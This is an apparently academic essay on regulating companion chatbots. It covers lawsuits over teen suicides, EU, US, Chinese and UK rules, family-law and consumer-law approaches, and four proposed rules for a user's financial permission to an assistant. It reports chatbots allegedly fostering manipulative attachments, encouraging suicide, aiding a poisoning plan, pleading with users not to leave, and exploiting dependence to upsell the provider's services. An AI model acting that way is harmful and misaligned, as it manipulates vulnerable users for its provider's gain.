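Several American families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had formed an emotionally and sexually manipulative relationship with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*, a federal judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech required dismissal. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

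In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and others. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The case therefore did not establish whether a company is liable for harm caused by an attachment that its product encouraged.

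The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. McGlynn and colleagues quote one message telling him that it was "honestly wise" not to open up to his mother about his pain. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's response that his misuse of the product at least partly caused any harm. In another lawsuit, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence.

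On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states also filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share lawyers and many identical passages, and repeat many of the accusations that states had made against Meta before it settled in August. These too are allegations. But a state can sue without waiting for a particular user to feel harmed and decide to sue, so its lawsuit could address practices that leave users like Mara content.

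### Current rules for companion chatbots

Legislators have concentrated on disclosure, self-harm and children, so their rules would rarely affect an adult's agreement with a provider.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that users be told they are dealing with a chatbot. Mara has always known that her assistant is software, but *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) points out that people form attachments even when they know this.

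Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

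Teo and colleagues argue that neither ban fits AI companions well. The company may not have intended manipulation, since harmful replies can result from training a system on users' ratings. Article 5(1)(a) concerns decisions, but an attachment can change someone's life without any single decision to examine. Article 5(1)(b) lists vulnerabilities that people already have, whereas a user may become vulnerable through the relationship itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines, significant harm can build up over time, but it is assessed case by case.

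On the facts so far, neither ban would cover Mara's assistant. Its terms were accurate, she has none of the listed vulnerabilities, and a more expensive subscription is hardly significant harm. She would have a stronger argument if the company had deliberately trained the assistant to wear users down and she had lost her savings.

Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to give crisis line details to users who mention self-harm. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also restricts sexualised or manipulative features for minors, according to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*. These measures could save lives, but they would not affect Mara's standing permission.

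In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) compare these two laws with Australia's online safety code and OpenAI's own policies. They think Australia has strong controls on access and content and holds companies to account, but does too little about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. OpenAI's policies do more about those relationships, but with little outside accountability.

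China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable human-like custom agents as the rules approached. This suggests that companies may respond to regulation by withdrawing a product that some users value rather than changing it.

The UK has no general AI law. The Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers web search services and services where users share content with each other. McGlynn and colleagues described its scope as of 9 March 2026, when Parliament was debating changes. Replika was outside these categories because its users could not share what the chatbot generated. ChatGPT was covered only for content from a search index. A separate part of the Act requires age checks for chatbots that can generate pornography. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10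 per cent of global revenue, but an individual cannot claim compensation under the Act.

### Family law or consumer law

The law professor Clare Huntington argues in *AI Companions and Family Law* that legislators should borrow from family law. People become attached to AI companions, which makes them vulnerable. Family law already deals with this kind of vulnerability by supporting good relationships and intervening in abusive ones. Huntington believes the state has the same reasons to act when one side of the relationship is an AI system.

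She uses family law mainly to decide when the state should intervene, and does not want courts to treat a chatbot as a spouse. If the state ignores an imbalance of power, the stronger party stays in control, and here that party is the company. Children need more protection than adults, who have a stronger claim to make their own choices. She also points out that the law leaves alone a friend who gives advice on mental health, but requires a therapist who charges for it to be qualified. On this reasoning, companies that sell therapy chatbots should have to meet professional standards.

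Huntington told Columbia University that a chatbot user's real relationship is with the company behind it, even if it feels otherwise to the user. This makes it easier to decide who should answer for the chatbot's influence. But Huntington accepts that family law mostly leaves friendships alone, and Mara's assistant is closer to a friendly accountant than to a partner. Huntington also thinks regulating chatbots would avoid some of the harm family law does to poor and minority families, because the rules would restrict companies. That is largely right, though a user who loses a companion she relied on is also harmed.

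Teo and colleagues focus more on the business model, which they call "intimacy capitalism". A company sells a close relationship by subscription and can change it, end it, or charge more once the user depends on it. The conversations are private, so outsiders rarely see how the company uses this power. The term describes what companies can do and is not evidence of how often they do it. Teo and colleagues say that researchers still lack a theory of whom companion AI harms and in what circumstances.

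In *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* (2024), the human rights barrister Susie Alegre compares companion AI to "corporate coercive control". She wants governments to ban the sale of AI designed to replace human emotional relationships. A ban would be clear, but it would take companions away from people who benefit from them. Fraser and colleagues note that companions often complement human relationships rather than replace them.

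The rival view is that chatbots are consumer products and the law on misleading sales and defective goods is enough. Huntington agrees that consumer regulators and lawsuits may provide some relief. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) uses consumer law to argue for a ban on undisclosed promotion within companion conversations, because such promotion disguises a sale as part of a friendship. That rule would be easy to apply to an assistant that praised Mara and then recommended a product without disclosing that its provider earned a commission. A court would not have to decide whether she was dependent or whether her relationship with the assistant was real.

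Consumer law is probably enough for hidden advertising, but it would do less about an offer that is open and accurate. A court that looked only at the terms of Mara's standing permission would find nothing wrong with them. Something closer to undue influence is needed when the company benefits from a dependence that its product helped to create.

A broader duty might cover both. Fraser and colleagues favour a general duty of care on providers, partly because a list of specific harms does not address the company's power over users. In *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), the American technology think tank ITIF criticises a similar "duty of loyalty" in a North Carolina bill, arguing that companies would not know what such a vague duty required and might restrict access to avoid being sued. More specific rules would reduce that risk.

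### Four rules for the standing permission

Four rules modeled on existing law could apply to agreements like Mara's standing permission for the assistant to pay bills, move savings and buy services.

The simplest option is an age bar, under which a provider could not rely on the agreement of anyone below a certain age. Character.AI announced in 2025 that it would bar under-18s from its chatbots, and ITIF describes a Minnesota bill that would ban minors from using chatbots for recreation. Like the status rules on sex with children, an age bar avoids any argument about whether a particular child agreed freely.

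A ban for under-18s would do nothing for Mara. A teenager who had depended on a companion since she was 15 would lose the ban's protection on her 18th birthday, much as a groomed girl's agreement to sex begins to count at 16. A complete ban would affect many teenagers whose use is harmless, since 72 per cent of American teenagers have used AI chatbots, according to figures cited by Columbia University. Providers would also have to check users' ages, which means collecting more personal information. Barring under-18s only from romantic companions and spending permissions would leave them free to use chatbots for homework.

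For adults, legislators could create a rebuttable presumption modelled on undue influence. It would apply if a user had come to rely on a system and then agreed to something that benefited the provider in a way that called for an explanation. The provider would then have to prove that the user had agreed freely.

Mara relies on the assistant for her finances, so the presumption could apply to parts of her permission. The provider would have to explain why the assistant bought a more expensive version of itself or moved her savings to a bank that pays the provider commission, but not why it paid her electricity bill. For the upgrade, the provider could show that Mara had asked for it herself, or that the assistant had suggested it once and accepted her earlier refusals. If it could not, a court could order a refund and cancel the assistant's power to buy from its own provider. Mara could keep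 the bill payments, which she wants and which do her no obvious harm.

Other users would pay part of the cost of this presumption, because companies would raise prices to cover refunds. Companies would also have a reason to keep more conversation records to defend themselves. Few people would sue over a monthly subscription, so a regulator or a group of users would usually have to bring the claim.

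A duty to make leaving easy would not require anyone to judge whether Mara's agreement was genuine. Columbia University lists "Can users detach?" among the questions regulators might ask under Huntington's approach. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewell messages in several companion apps, but McGlynn and colleagues note that one app in the study, Flourish, used none. Companies can therefore avoid these messages.

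Under such a duty, Mara could cancel her standing permission in one step, without the assistant pleading with her not to. The company would also have to give her a list of her bills, accounts and payment dates that she or another service could use. Otherwise she might keep the assistant because she no longer knew what she owed. The duty should also apply when the company ends the service. Figueroa describes women in China who were distressed when a "boyfriend app" suddenly closed.

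This is probably the cheapest of the four rules, but a badly written version could be dangerous. If the law banned every message that might delay a goodbye, a companion could not respond properly to someone who said goodbye because they intended to kill themselves. An easy exit also does little for a user who does not want to leave.

Independent confirmation would help even if Mara was content. Before a major permission took effect, someone who did not profit from it would explain it to her away from the assistant. The rule should cover moving savings and buying from the provider, but not paying regular bills. Her bank could contact her through its own app, or she could speak to an adviser about larger sums. Another chatbot from the same company would not be independent. She should also have to reconfirm the permission after a major update, because the company might have changed the system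 she had decided to trust.

The main drawbacks of confirmation are delay and expense, and people may approve requests without reading them, as Mara already does with her payments. A person can also understand a decision without making it freely, a difficulty familiar from *Etridge*. Mara would probably confirm the permission, but an adviser might persuade her to set a monthly limit, which would protect most of her savings whether or not she had agreed freely.
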